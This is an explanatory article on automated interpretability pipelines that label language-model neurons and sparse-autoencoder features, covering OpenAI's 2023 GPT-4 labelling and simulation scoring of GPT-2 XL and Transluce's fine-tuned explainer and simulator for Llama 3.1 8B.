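# Open pipelines for labelling neurons and sparse-autoencoder features: Transluce, EleutherAI and Neuronpedia

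## Neuron and feature labels, and OpenAI's 2023 pipeline

Automated labelling is a technique in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a trained AI model. One language model reads text on which a small part of another language model becomes active, and writes a short description of what that part responds to. This description is called a label, and also an explanation, description or interpretation in papers. A second step grades the label, usually by testing how well a model given only the label can predict where the part is active.

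In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label every neuron of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). Outside the large AI companies, the research groups Transluce and EleutherAI have since built their own open versions of the pipeline, and the website Neuronpedia hosts labels that anyone can look up. All three start from OpenAI's loop of writing a label and then testing it, and most of their changes address difficulties the OpenAI team had already met.

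### What there is to label

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries each token through a stack of layers as a long list of numbers. In GPT-2 and its relatives each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token's list separately. The neurons are the units of the MLP. Neuron *j* multiplies the list *x* that reaches it by its own weights *w*ⱼ, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function *f*:

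aⱼ = f(wⱼ · x)

The result is the neuron's activation at that token, so a text of 64 tokens gives 64 activations for each neuron. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as active wherever its activation is positive.

Some neurons are easy to label because their high activations all fall on one kind of text. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli et al., 2024) lists several that the OpenAI team found in GPT-2 XL. One is active on phrases that express certainty or confidence. Another is active on "together" only after "get", and a third on "had" in sentences about how things might have gone. A fourth is active on sequences that break their own pattern, such as 1, 2, 3, 5.

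Most neurons, unlike these, are polysemantic, meaning they are active in largely unrelated contexts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a unit that is active on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles, which no short phrase can accurately cover. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a combination of many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

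A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second and much simpler network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes the activations φ(x) of one layer at one token and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Zhang and Wang write the two halves of the network as

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W(φ(x) − b_d) + b_e)ᵢ

φ̂(x) = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The first line computes how active each entry in the dictionary is. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the network learns the numbers in W, b_e and b_d. The second line rebuilds the original activations by adding up the directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its activity fᵢ. There are many more directions than numbers in φ(x), and training pushes the network to rebuild its input accurately while leaving nearly all the fᵢ at zero. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues,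 2024) studied SAEs in which fewer than 60 of the fᵢ were non-zero at any one token.

Each direction is called a feature, or a latent in some papers. Researchers have found that features are interpretable and perhaps closer to representing one concept each than neurons are, though training doesn't guarantee this. Features and neurons both give one number per token, so a pipeline that OpenAI built for neurons also runs on features, although a feature's number is usually zero.

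Language models have too many neurons and features for people to label by hand. GPT-2 XL, a small model by 2023 standards, has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in total. At five minutes per neuron, one person would need about 25,600 hours to label them, or about thirteen years of full-time work. SAEs add to the number because they are designed to have more units than the layer they describe. In *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, OpenAI reported training one with 16 million features on GPT-4, which would take one person more than six hundred years to label at the same pace. OpenAI said it automated labelling because manual inspection does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Its broader aim was to hand parts of alignment research to AI systems, and it expected the labels to improve as the models writing them did.

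### From excerpts to a label

The model whose neurons need labels is the subject model, here GPT-2 XL, and the model that writes the labels is the explainer, here GPT-4. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the subject model and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they then picked the five excerpts that contained its highest single activations. These excerpts are the neuron's exemplars, and they are the only information the explainer receives about it.

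Pichat and colleagues report that the OpenAI team found that using more than five excerpts did not noticeably raise the labels' scores, and that including excerpts with weaker activations lowered them. But a neuron may respond strongly to one thing and moderately to several others, and a label based on its five strongest activations will describe only the first. Pichat and colleagues object to the method for this reason, and in their own study of the same neurons they examined the hundred tokens with the highest average activation.

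The explainer receives each exemplar as a list of tokens, one per line, each followed by a tab and the neuron's activation at that token. Activations are scaled for each neuron to whole numbers from 0 to 10, so a token at a quarter of the neuron's peak would show as a 2 or a 3. This puts neurons with very different ranges into one format and keeps the numbers short enough for a language model to handle. Feldhus and Kopf point out that it also loses detail. The prompt begins with worked examples that pair other neurons' excerpts with good labels, and the explainer continues the pattern by labelling the new neuron. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* reproduced one of GPT-4's labels, which described a neuron as responding to movies, characters and entertainment.

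Text in this format is hard to read. Lee and colleagues found that it takes four times as many tokens as the plain excerpt, and that the prompt for one neuron averages 2,338 tokens. They tried simpler layouts, including the plain excerpt followed by a list of the tokens on which the neuron was most active. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the layouts scored about the same. The format therefore made GPT-3.5's labels worse, but it cannot be the reason so many of GPT-4's labels scored badly.

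### Predicting activations from the label

The pipeline tests the label by prediction, because a plausible label can be wrong. A third model, the simulator, receives the label and an excerpt, but not the neuron's activations, and estimates the activation at each token on the same 0-to-10 scale. OpenAI used GPT-4 for this as well. If the label captures what the neuron responds to, the estimates should rise and fall with the real activations.

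Later work still uses this task layout. The simulator prompt in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) includes a toy example with a label about vowels and the letters a to f as its text. Each letter is on its own line, followed by a tab and a blank. In the completed version, the blanks after a and e contain 10 and the others contain 0. The real label and excerpt follow in the same format.

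OpenAI's simulator did not simply write a number into each blank. A language model computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the OpenAI team used those probabilities. If p_t(k) is the probability that the simulator gives to the number k as the activation of token t, the simulated activation is the expected value

s_t = Σ k · p_t(k), with k running from 0 to 10.

If the simulator assigns a probability of 60% to 7, 30% to 8 and 10% to 0, the simulated activation is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.6. When the probability is split between "strongly active" and "silent", the simulated activation falls between the two, which is a better guess on average than either whole number.

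Simulating an excerpt's activations is slow if the model fills in the blanks in order, because it has to run once for each blank. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the OpenAI team's shortcut, a prompt called "all at once". The prompt has a placeholder in every blank, so the simulator can process the whole text in a single pass. A language model computes next-token probabilities at every position of its input, so the probabilities just before each placeholder are the predictions that the pipeline needs. The simulator sees only the placeholders, not its own earlier guesses.

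The shortcut works only for someone who can read those probabilities, which providers supply as logarithms (log-probabilities). OpenAI could read them from its own model, but outsiders mostly could not. Lee and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator because GPT-4's public interface did not return them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper to apply OpenAI's procedure to SAE features, used GPT-4 to write the labels but also simulated with GPT-3.5. Others stopped using the probabilities. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, the simulator is prompted to write its estimates as a list of numbers between 0 and 10. Any chat model can do this, but it gives a single written answer instead of an average over the model's possible answers.

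### The simulation score

The grade of a label is the simulation score, the Pearson correlation between the simulated and the real activations. Write a_t for the real activation at token t, s_t for the simulated one, and ā and s̄ for their averages. Then

r = Σ (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √[ Σ (a_t − ā)² × Σ (s_t − s̄)² ]

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) explains that OpenAI's code computes the sums over all tokens of all scoring excerpts at once. A score of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between the simulated and real values, and a score of 0 means no linear relation. Doubling all the simulated values, or adding 3 to each, does not change r, so the simulated values can score well without matching the size of the neuron's real activations.

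An invented example shows how the score works for two candidate labels, one good and one loose. The neuron responds to surnames, and the text is the five-token "When Marie Curie spoke publicly".

| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "surnames" | Simulated from "names of people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marie | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Curie | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| spoke | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| publicly | 2 | 0 | 0 |

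The real activations average 2, so they differ from their average by −2, −2, 6, −2 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 48. The values simulated from "surnames" average 1.6, and their squared differences add up to 37.2. Multiplying the two sets of differences token by token and adding the products gives 40. The score is 40 / √(48 × 37.2), or about 0.95. The small activation wrongly predicted on "Marie" and the missed activation on "publicly" lower the score only slightly.

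The values simulated from "names of people" average 2.8. Their squared differences add up to 58.8, and the products add up to 28, so the score is 28 / √(48 × 58.8), or about 0.53. The looser label matches the right token but also matches a wrong one, which nearly halves the score.

The score also depends on which excerpts are used to compute it. The OpenAI team used excerpts that the explainer had not seen, and chose them in two ways. The first was to draw them at random. Random excerpts are the fairer sample of what the neuron does, but a rarely active neuron may not be active in any of them, which leaves nothing to predict. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used scoring sets of 640 tokens, too few for a random draw to contain a strong activation of any but the most common features. The second way, "top-and-random" scoring, is the usual remedy. It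 mixes random excerpts with ones where the neuron is highly active, and that paper used five of each. Scores on random excerpts alone are much lower.

Random excerpts are included to lower the scores of labels that are too broad, but whether they do so depends partly on chance. Suppose the example also included a second text, "Then Rosa met Tom again", on which the neuron does not activate. The label "surnames" correctly predicts zeros for this text, and its score over all ten tokens stays at 0.95. The label "names of people" wrongly predicts activations on "Rosa" and "Tom", and its score falls from 0.53 to 0.34. If the second text instead contains no names, both labels correctly predict zeros, and the broad label's score rises from 0.53 to 0.62. A handful of random excerpts will seldom include text that fits a broad label but does not activate the neuron.

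EleutherAI makes a similar complaint about a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every case in which the feature is active but also many in which it isn't, so it has high recall and low precision. Simulation scoring tends to favour recall. The example goes back to OpenAI's own project, where Leo Gao discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that the labels were too broad, according to the credits of Bills and colleagues' paper.

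Feldhus and Kopf also worry that the score measures both the label and the simulator. A low score may come from a bad label or from a simulator that misread a good one, and a high score may partly reflect the simulator's own skill at guessing patterns. The OpenAI team checked the score in several ways. They made 19 "neuron puzzles" by hand, which were artificial activation patterns whose right label was known in advance. They also tested whether people preferred the higher-scoring labels, in case the explainer was writing labels that worked for the simulator but meant nothing to a human reader. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of lecture notes on the paper by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that people did prefer them.

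A third check went to the subject model itself. Atkinson and Feucht call it the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL is running, and measures how far the model's next-token predictions shift as a result. The yardstick is the shift that follows when the neuron is stuck at its average value μ:

ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(simulated, real)] / E[JSD(average, real)]

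JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are, and E is the average over many texts. A label scores 1 if its simulated activations leave the model's output unchanged, and 0 if it does no better than the constant μ. Running the subject model again for every neuron takes a lot of compute, so the team used this score only on a sample. On that sample, it agreed with the correlation well enough that they relied on the correlation elsewhere.

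### How GPT-2 XL's neurons scored

Most of the labels were poor. Pichat and colleagues report an average score of 0.15 across all 307,200 neurons, and Chen got 0.160 on 400 neurons drawn from the published data. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the prediction accounts for, so a label that scores 0.15 accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in its neuron's activations. Even these scores may overstate the labels' quality. The scoring files list each neuron's top excerpts first, and Chen found that a rule that ignores the label and predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts averages 0.227 on the same 400 neurons. He chose that rule after seeing the data, so its average is somewhat optimistic, but a label that cannot beat it gives the simulator very little information about which tokens matter.

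OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons with labels that scored 0.8 or more, about 0.3% of the total. It took such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on the excerpts that activate it most strongly. It added that most of these neurons are not very interesting. They are also mostly in the early layers, according to Lee and colleagues, and average scores fall towards the later ones. Early layers tend to deal with individual words and later ones with context, so this is roughly what one would expect if the pipeline works best on neurons that respond to particular tokens. Dan Mossing, a co-author of the paper, found many of the neurons that the team considered more interesting by comparing labels with a table of each neuron's average activation on each token, regardless of context.

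Several changes raised the scores. Revision was the closest to how a researcher would work. After writing a label, GPT-4 proposed texts that might be counterexamples, the pipeline ran them through GPT-2 XL to measure the neuron's activations, and GPT-4 used the results to rewrite the label. For the "don't stop" neuron and the label "the word stop", a useful counterexample would be a sentence about a bus stop. The neuron would not activate on it, which would show that the word alone is not enough. Revision supplies near-misses that a few random excerpts are unlikely to contain, and it targets the labels' most common fault, being too broad. More capable explainer models also wrote better labels, though even GPT-4's were worse than those of human writers.

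The team also improved scores by changing what was labelled. They trained subject models with different activation functions, the *f* in the formula for a neuron, and found that the neurons in these models were easier to label. They also looked for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that were easier to label than single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 write a label for it and simulated its activations from the label. They then adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with the simulated ones, which they held fixed, and repeated the cycle with a new label. In layer 10, single neurons scored 0.147 on average, while the resulting directions averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons.

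That figure needs some care, because the procedure directly optimises the score it reports, and the model may make little use of a direction that fits its label well. Still, it is evidence against the view that GPT-4 was too weak to describe anything in GPT-2 XL. Much of the difficulty came from using the neuron as the unit, and SAEs, which are meant to find better units without using labels, became the main alternative.

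When OpenAI applied the same method to larger subject models, the scores dropped, steeply in Atkinson and Feucht's reading of the data. OpenAI suggested that the later layers of larger models might be harder to explain. The drop was the least encouraging result because the case for automating the work had rested on models too large for people to inspect.

### The release and the limits OpenAI admitted

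OpenAI published its labels and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, together with a website for browsing them and code for writing and scoring labels with the models on its public API. For each neuron, the data include GPT-4's label, the scoring excerpts, the real activations and GPT-4's simulated activation for every token. The simulated activations let other researchers recompute a score, or test a different way of scoring, without paying for the simulation again, and Chen's comparison three years later depended on them. OpenAI also released lists of the neurons and tokens most strongly connected to each neuron. It said it hoped others would find ways to write labels that scored higher.

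OpenAI had asked for short labels, but it acknowledged that some neurons may do things no short text can describe, either because they mix many concepts or because they track one that people have no word for. It also acknowledged that its labels describe only the input text a neuron responds to. A neuron that is active on full stops might prepare the model to begin the next word with a capital letter or keep count of sentences, and the label "full stops" would be equally accurate in both cases.

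OpenAI also warned that the labels describe a correlation, not the mechanism behind it, so a high-scoring label could fail badly on text unlike the excerpts used to produce it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later tested the labels as predictions about new text and found that even the best-scoring ones were far from faithful.

The last item on OpenAI's list was the amount of computation. Choi and colleagues at Transluce, who wanted to score many candidate labels for every neuron of a newer model, traced most of it to the simulator. A model that works from a prompt alone has to be large to do the task, and the tabs and placeholders make every prompt long. The "all at once" prompt did not reduce the computation enough to make their plan practical.

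## Transluce's fine-tuned explainer and simulator for Llama 3.1 8B

Transluce is a non-profit research lab that launched in October 2024 with three tools for studying language models, including a labelling pipeline. In its founding letter, Transluce argued that companies have a commercial conflict of interest in judging the safety of their own AI systems, so outsiders should have open tools for inspecting them. Choi and colleagues built the pipeline for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open-weight chat model with eight billion parameters, and labelled every MLP neuron in it.

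Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total. Choi and colleagues gave each neuron two labels, one for positive activations and one for negative, and chose each label from 25 candidates, which makes about 23 million candidates overall. Testing each candidate on 25 excerpts requires more than 570 million simulations, far too many for OpenAI's prompted simulator. Choi and colleagues therefore trained a small model solely for simulation, which reduced the cost of the whole procedure to about five cents per neuron.

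### Two sets of exemplars for each neuron

The excerpts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, and FineWeb, a large collection of web text from which the team took 10 billion tokens. The team used both because the subject model learned from web text before it became a chat model, and its neurons might respond to either. A chat excerpt is the first 95 tokens of a conversation, including the 30 tokens that begin every Llama chat. The team put the same 30 tokens before each 65-token web excerpt, so the model processes it as a user message. Because the chat excerpts stop so early, they can't show how a neuron responds to text deep in a long conversation.

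The team split the excerpts equally into training, validation and test sets. They took the explainer's exemplars from the training set, used the validation set to choose among candidate labels, and used the test set to check the chosen labels.

Llama's neurons need two labels because, unlike GPT-2 XL's, they can have large negative activations. Llama has a gated MLP, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input *z* and multiplies them after passing one through a function called SiLU:

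a = SiLU(g) × u, where g = w₁ · z and u = w₂ · z

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative, so the first sum acts as a gate for the second. If g is 4, a u of 3 gives an activation of about 11.8, and a u of −3 gives about −11.8. If g is −4, the gate is almost closed, and a u of 3 gives only about −0.2. The neuron can therefore have a large positive or large negative activation, depending on the sign of u.

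A neuron's positive and negative activations can come from largely unrelated inputs. When the gate is well open, the activation is roughly g × u, which equals ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²]. It is large and positive when g + u is large, and large and negative when g − u is large. The first case depends on how well the input matches w₁ + w₂, and the second on how well it matches w₁ − w₂. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that these two directions are nearly at right angles, and therefore count each neuron as two features.

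Choi and colleagues collected one set of exemplars with a neuron's highest activations and another with its lowest, and labelled the sets separately. The two sets are sometimes related. For example, one neuron has its highest activations on text such as "east coast" and "eastern Sierra", and its lowest on text about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest.

Both sets cover only extreme activations, so the labels describe only those. Choi and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that the neurons behind a behaviour they were studying sometimes had activations outside the range the labels cover. Shabalin and Piotrowski later tested how much this matters in another model, Gemma 3 4B. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP layer's computation using sparse features. In a test of whether a unit has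 a single meaning, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on excerpts with the highest activations, but noticeably worse on excerpts from the whole range. The neurons' weaker activations fell into several coherent clusters, so a Transluce label can describe the top cluster correctly and miss the others.

### Writing many labels and keeping one

Transluce's explainer receives ordinary text, with double curly brackets around the tokens whose activations exceed a threshold, instead of OpenAI's list of tokens and numbers. This format omits the exact activation values but keeps the sentences readable. The threshold varies so that every prompt has at least three marked tokens. The pipeline also adds one worked example to the prompt, chosen at random from OpenAI's 19 neuron puzzles.

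The explainer then writes *k* candidate labels for the same neuron. To make the candidates differ, the pipeline draws a new selection of 10 to 20 exemplars and a new worked example for each prompt. It scores every candidate and keeps the best, a procedure called best-of-*k*.

Neuron 8,883 in layer 31 (L31/N8883) shows why one attempt at an explanation isn't enough. Four of its exemplars are an all-caps shareholder notice, a Russian message about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. The explainer produced five candidate explanations from these and similar excerpts, given here in shortened form.

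| Candidate label | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

Each of the four excerpts contains the letters "ab", in "ABLE", "NOTABUG", the Italian "stabilito" and, in Cyrillic, the Russian "наборов". The excerpts have no subject in common. The best label names the fragment. The second has the right letters but leaves out that they occur together and can be lowercase. The third looks like an attempt to read "stab" as part of a word's meaning. The last two describe the kind of document some of the excerpts come from.

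A single attempt at this neuron would have had a one-in-five chance of producing the good label, and would have scored 0.25 on average. Picking two of the five candidates at random and keeping the better one would give an average of 0.45. The average rises to 0.61 with three candidates, 0.74 with four and 0.86 with all five, so each additional candidate helps less than the one before.

Choi and colleagues found the same pattern across 2,000 random neurons, and it was regular enough to predict. They plotted the average score of the best label against *k*, using GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, as the explainer. The points followed a power law that levels off at a ceiling, which one can write as

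s(k) = s∞ − c · k^(−α)

Here s∞ is the ceiling, and c and α are constants fitted to the data. Doubling the number of candidates closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the ceiling each time. The team fitted the curve to values of *k* up to 25, and it correctly predicted the averages for values up to 50. They could therefore estimate the gain from extra candidates before generating them, and see that no number of candidates would take the explainer past its ceiling.

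More candidates also raise the risk of overfitting, because the top-scoring label may just happen to suit the excerpts used for scoring. To measure this, the team rescored the winning labels of 100 random neurons on the test excerpts. The scores on the two sets were highly correlated and differed by only 0.04 on average, so at *k* = 25 the best label's lead is mostly real. Most of the scores Transluce reported are still probably a little too high, because the team used the validation excerpts for everything except the comparison with human labels. Scoring the whole database on the test excerpts would have taken another 116 GPU hours.

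### Training the simulator

Each candidate's score is the simulation score from OpenAI's pipeline, computed on 25 validation excerpts. Twenty of these have the neuron's most extreme activations and five are random, which is too few to catch most labels that are too broad. This was a problem in early trials of Monitor, an interface that Transluce built on the labels, because users needed to know in which related contexts a neuron stays inactive to change a model's behaviour through its neurons. Choi and colleagues concluded that they needed a score that measures precision.

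Transluce made the simulator by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model whose neurons it was labelling. The simulator takes a label followed by a plain excerpt. At each token of the excerpt, it predicts the neuron's activation on the scale from 0 to 10 instead of predicting the next token. In one training example, the label is about due dates and deadlines, and the excerpt is "Submissions are due September 1st". The excerpt has eight tokens, so the model learns to output eight numbers, and training ignores its output at every other position.

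Transluce's simulator needs only one pass through the model, as did OpenAI's "all at once" prompt, but it uses less computation because its input is shorter and its model is smaller. The computation in a pass grows roughly with the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters. Because Transluce's model learned the task in training, it can be small, and its input needs only the label and the excerpt.

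A simulator should learn from accurate labels paired with real activations, but the team didn't have accurate labels, and writing them by hand would have been expensive. They solved this problem in two stages.

In the first stage, Transluce used 2,109 neurons with 25 excerpts for each sign, or 105,450 excerpts. They paired each excerpt with a label chosen at random from that neuron's pool of candidates, good or bad. This can work because a wrong label has no consistent relation to the activations, so most of what the model can learn comes from the labels that fit. They trained the first simulator for 1,500 steps on batches of 64 excerpts.

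In the second stage, they used the first simulator to choose the best candidate label for each of 2,000 new neurons. They then trained a second simulator only on those labels, with five excerpts per label, for 650 steps on batches of 32. This second simulator scored the labels in the database.

Some neurons respond to the special tokens that mark where a chat begins or where a speaker's turn starts and ends. A good label for such a neuron has to name these tokens, but the simulator would process a special token inside a label as a real marker. The team therefore added four new tokens to stand for the markers' names. They also made sure that the first stage of training included 109 neurons whose labels mention such markers.

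Choi and colleagues cautioned that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between wording and activations that a person wouldn't recognise, and then give high scores to labels that tell people little. The pipeline could make this worse, because the explainer's labels train the simulator, which then selects the labels that train the next explainer. A phrase that happens to work for the simulator could spread through the database even if people find it obscure. As a check, the team rescored some labels with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted in OpenAI's way without fine-tuning. Its scores were lower but ranked the sets of labels in the same order, both when the team compared prompt formats and when they compared the pipeline's labels with a person's. This makes it unlikely that the labels work only for the explainer and simulator, but it doesn't show that people would understand them. Choi and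 colleagues suggested training future simulators on activations that people had predicted from the labels.

### From GPT-4o-mini to an open explainer

The team used distillation twice to teach the explainer to write the kind of label that would be selected, without generating 50 candidates each time. In distillation, one model trains on the selected outputs of another.

| Explainer | Training data | What it produced |
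|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None beyond its original training | 50 candidates per label for 2,000 neurons |
| Distilled GPT-4o-mini | The best of those 50 | 25 candidates per label for all 458,752 neurons |
| Distilled Llama 3.1 8B | The best of those 25, for 8,000 neurons | An explainer that anyone can download |

In each round, the new explainer learns to produce the winning label from a set of 10 to 20 exemplars, without a worked example in its prompt. Choi and colleagues estimated that ordinary GPT-4o-mini would need 150 candidates to match the score that the version distilled in the first round reaches with 50. The second round, from GPT-4o-mini to Llama, raised scores again but by much less. The fitted ceiling also rose at each step, so the distilled explainers needed fewer candidates and could reach better labels than the original explainer could have found by sampling alone.

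The team used the distilled GPT-4o-mini to generate the labels in the released database, even though the distilled Llama model scored slightly higher. They chose GPT-4o-mini because it was faster, since it ran on OpenAI's servers while Llama was limited by the number of GPUs the team had.

Transluce published the weights of the Llama explainer and the simulator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face at the end of October 2024. Outsiders can't download the GPT-4o-mini explainer that wrote the database, because GPT-4o-mini is proprietary. The code is in Transluce's *observatory* (2024), a public repository under the permissive MIT licence that also contains Monitor. With these weights and this code, others can write and score labels for new neurons without OpenAI's models, although the repository's standard setup still includes supplying OpenAI and Anthropic access keys.

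### Prompts that helped and prompts that didn't

Choi and colleagues tested three choices in the explainer's prompt, each time with ordinary GPT-4o-mini writing the labels. The first was the format, where marked text gave better labels than OpenAI's pairs of tokens and activations. The simulator's training favoured marked text, because it had used labels written from that format, but the prompted 70B simulator gave the same result on 100 neurons. Lee and colleagues had found that simpler layouts helped GPT-3.5 but made little difference to GPT-4, so the format may matter mainly for weaker explainers. The format also explains only part of the improvement over OpenAI, since the labels Transluce wrote from OpenAI's format still scored above OpenAI's average.

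The second test varied the number of worked examples. Every addition lowered the scores, although one usually expects a model to do better with more examples. Choi and colleagues suggested that more examples make the candidates resemble one another, which leaves best-of-*k* less variety to choose from. They noted that this can't be the whole explanation, because a single example also did best at *k* = 1, where there is only one candidate.

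The third test used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the explainer to reason step by step before giving a label. This also lowered the scores, and the team again suspected a loss of variety. The prompt may be partly responsible, because the team wrote only two worked examples of the reasoning steps, whereas the standard prompt draws on 19 puzzles. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and newer models trained specifically to reason might behave differently.

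### Scores across the layers

Average scores in Llama fall from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rise again, whereas in GPT-2 XL they had fallen towards the later layers. The same fall and rise appeared when the team labelled 2,000 random neurons with ordinary GPT-4o-mini and with the distilled Llama model, so the pattern isn't specific to one explainer. The last layers are close to the model's output and may contain many neurons that, like L31/N8883, deal with particular pieces of words, and short labels describe such neurons well.

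In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, the distribution of scores has two peaks, so these layers contain one group of neurons with good labels and another with poor ones. A label's own score is therefore a better guide to its quality than the layer's average. In most layers, the most common scores are around 0.5 or higher, compared with close to 0 in OpenAI's data.

### Why Transluce labelled neurons

By October 2024, many researchers had moved from neurons to SAE features, which Transluce's pipeline can also label. Choi and colleagues chose neurons because they had found neuron labels useful in practice and because neurons need no training beyond the model's own. They also saw some value in the way neurons mix concepts. Monitor showed neurons with labels about the Bible that were active on unrelated text. If the model stores two concepts in one neuron, such activity could cause an error, and a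 researcher who looks only at separated features might miss the cause.

Transluce later gave this choice more support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how many neurons and how many SAE features are needed to account for a behaviour. Their main test was subject–verb agreement, such as whether the model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They ranked the units by estimated effect on the answer, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average activations. If the model still behaves as before, the kept units form a circuit that is enough to explain the behaviour. About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect results, and SAE-feature circuits of the same size did no better. Arora and colleagues added that an SAE only approximates the model, so some of the model's computation always ends up in an error term that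 no feature describes.

This shows that a few neurons can control a behaviour, but not that each of them has one meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results on the second point are mixed. Across 13 public transcoders, many features were close copies of single neurons, and in late layers these copies often accounted for about half of all feature activity or more. But single neurons rarely matched narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best-matching transcoder feature and the best-matching neuron, then looked at the text on which each was most active. The feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. A database of neuron labels is therefore likely to lack entries for narrow concepts, however good the labels are.

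### How Transluce has used and replaced the labels

Monitor, the first tool to use the labels, lets a person search them in plain language, see which neurons are active in a conversation, and strengthen or suppress groups of neurons. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk on Transluce's tools, Steinhardt described using Monitor to study why language models often claim that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. Meng and colleagues at Transluce traced such mistakes in Llama to neurons related to dates (as dates, 9.11 comes after 9.8). The mistakes went away when they suppressed those neurons.

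Arora and colleagues used the database to interpret their circuits. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer. They then hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". For five of the six groups, scaling the neurons' activations up or down changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's name. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. The result shows that some labels can be used to find neurons with the expected effects. It is weaker evidence about the typical label, because the researchers selected neurons whose labels made sense.

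The label for one neuron in the "say a capital" group also leaves out what the neuron does. It describes the word "is" in statements about state capitals, which is a fair account of where the neuron is active, but the researchers had to change the neuron's activation to learn its effect. When they scaled this one neuron, the model answered most of 50 similar questions with the state instead of its capital.

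Because hundreds of neurons had to be sorted by hand, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *ADAG*, which groups neurons that play similar roles in a circuit and labels the groups. Ordinary exemplars mark only where a neuron is active, and the cause may be much earlier in the text, so they used excerpts that mark which earlier tokens caused the activation. When they examined 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. The new data still consist of one number per token, so Transluce's 2024 explainer and simulator could process them without changes. Those two models had not been trained to describe a group's effect on Llama's output, so Arora and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 for that task.

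Labels play a smaller role in other work at Transluce. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder that reduces the subject model's activations at each token to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and a decoder that reads these concepts and answers questions about the model in ordinary language. The 2024 pipeline labelled every concept in the dictionary, so a person can check whether the active concepts support the decoder's answers. When the subject model made mistakes comparing decimals, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers, and concepts with labels about dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases.

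A second check of this kind was weaker. The subject model refused 50 harmful requests, and the decoder named legal liability as the reason in about half of its answers. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentions legal or formal contexts. But that label lists full stops first and also covers "references to future events", so the concept may have been active for reasons unrelated to the law. Precision matters more when labels serve as evidence, because a vague label can seem to confirm almost anything.

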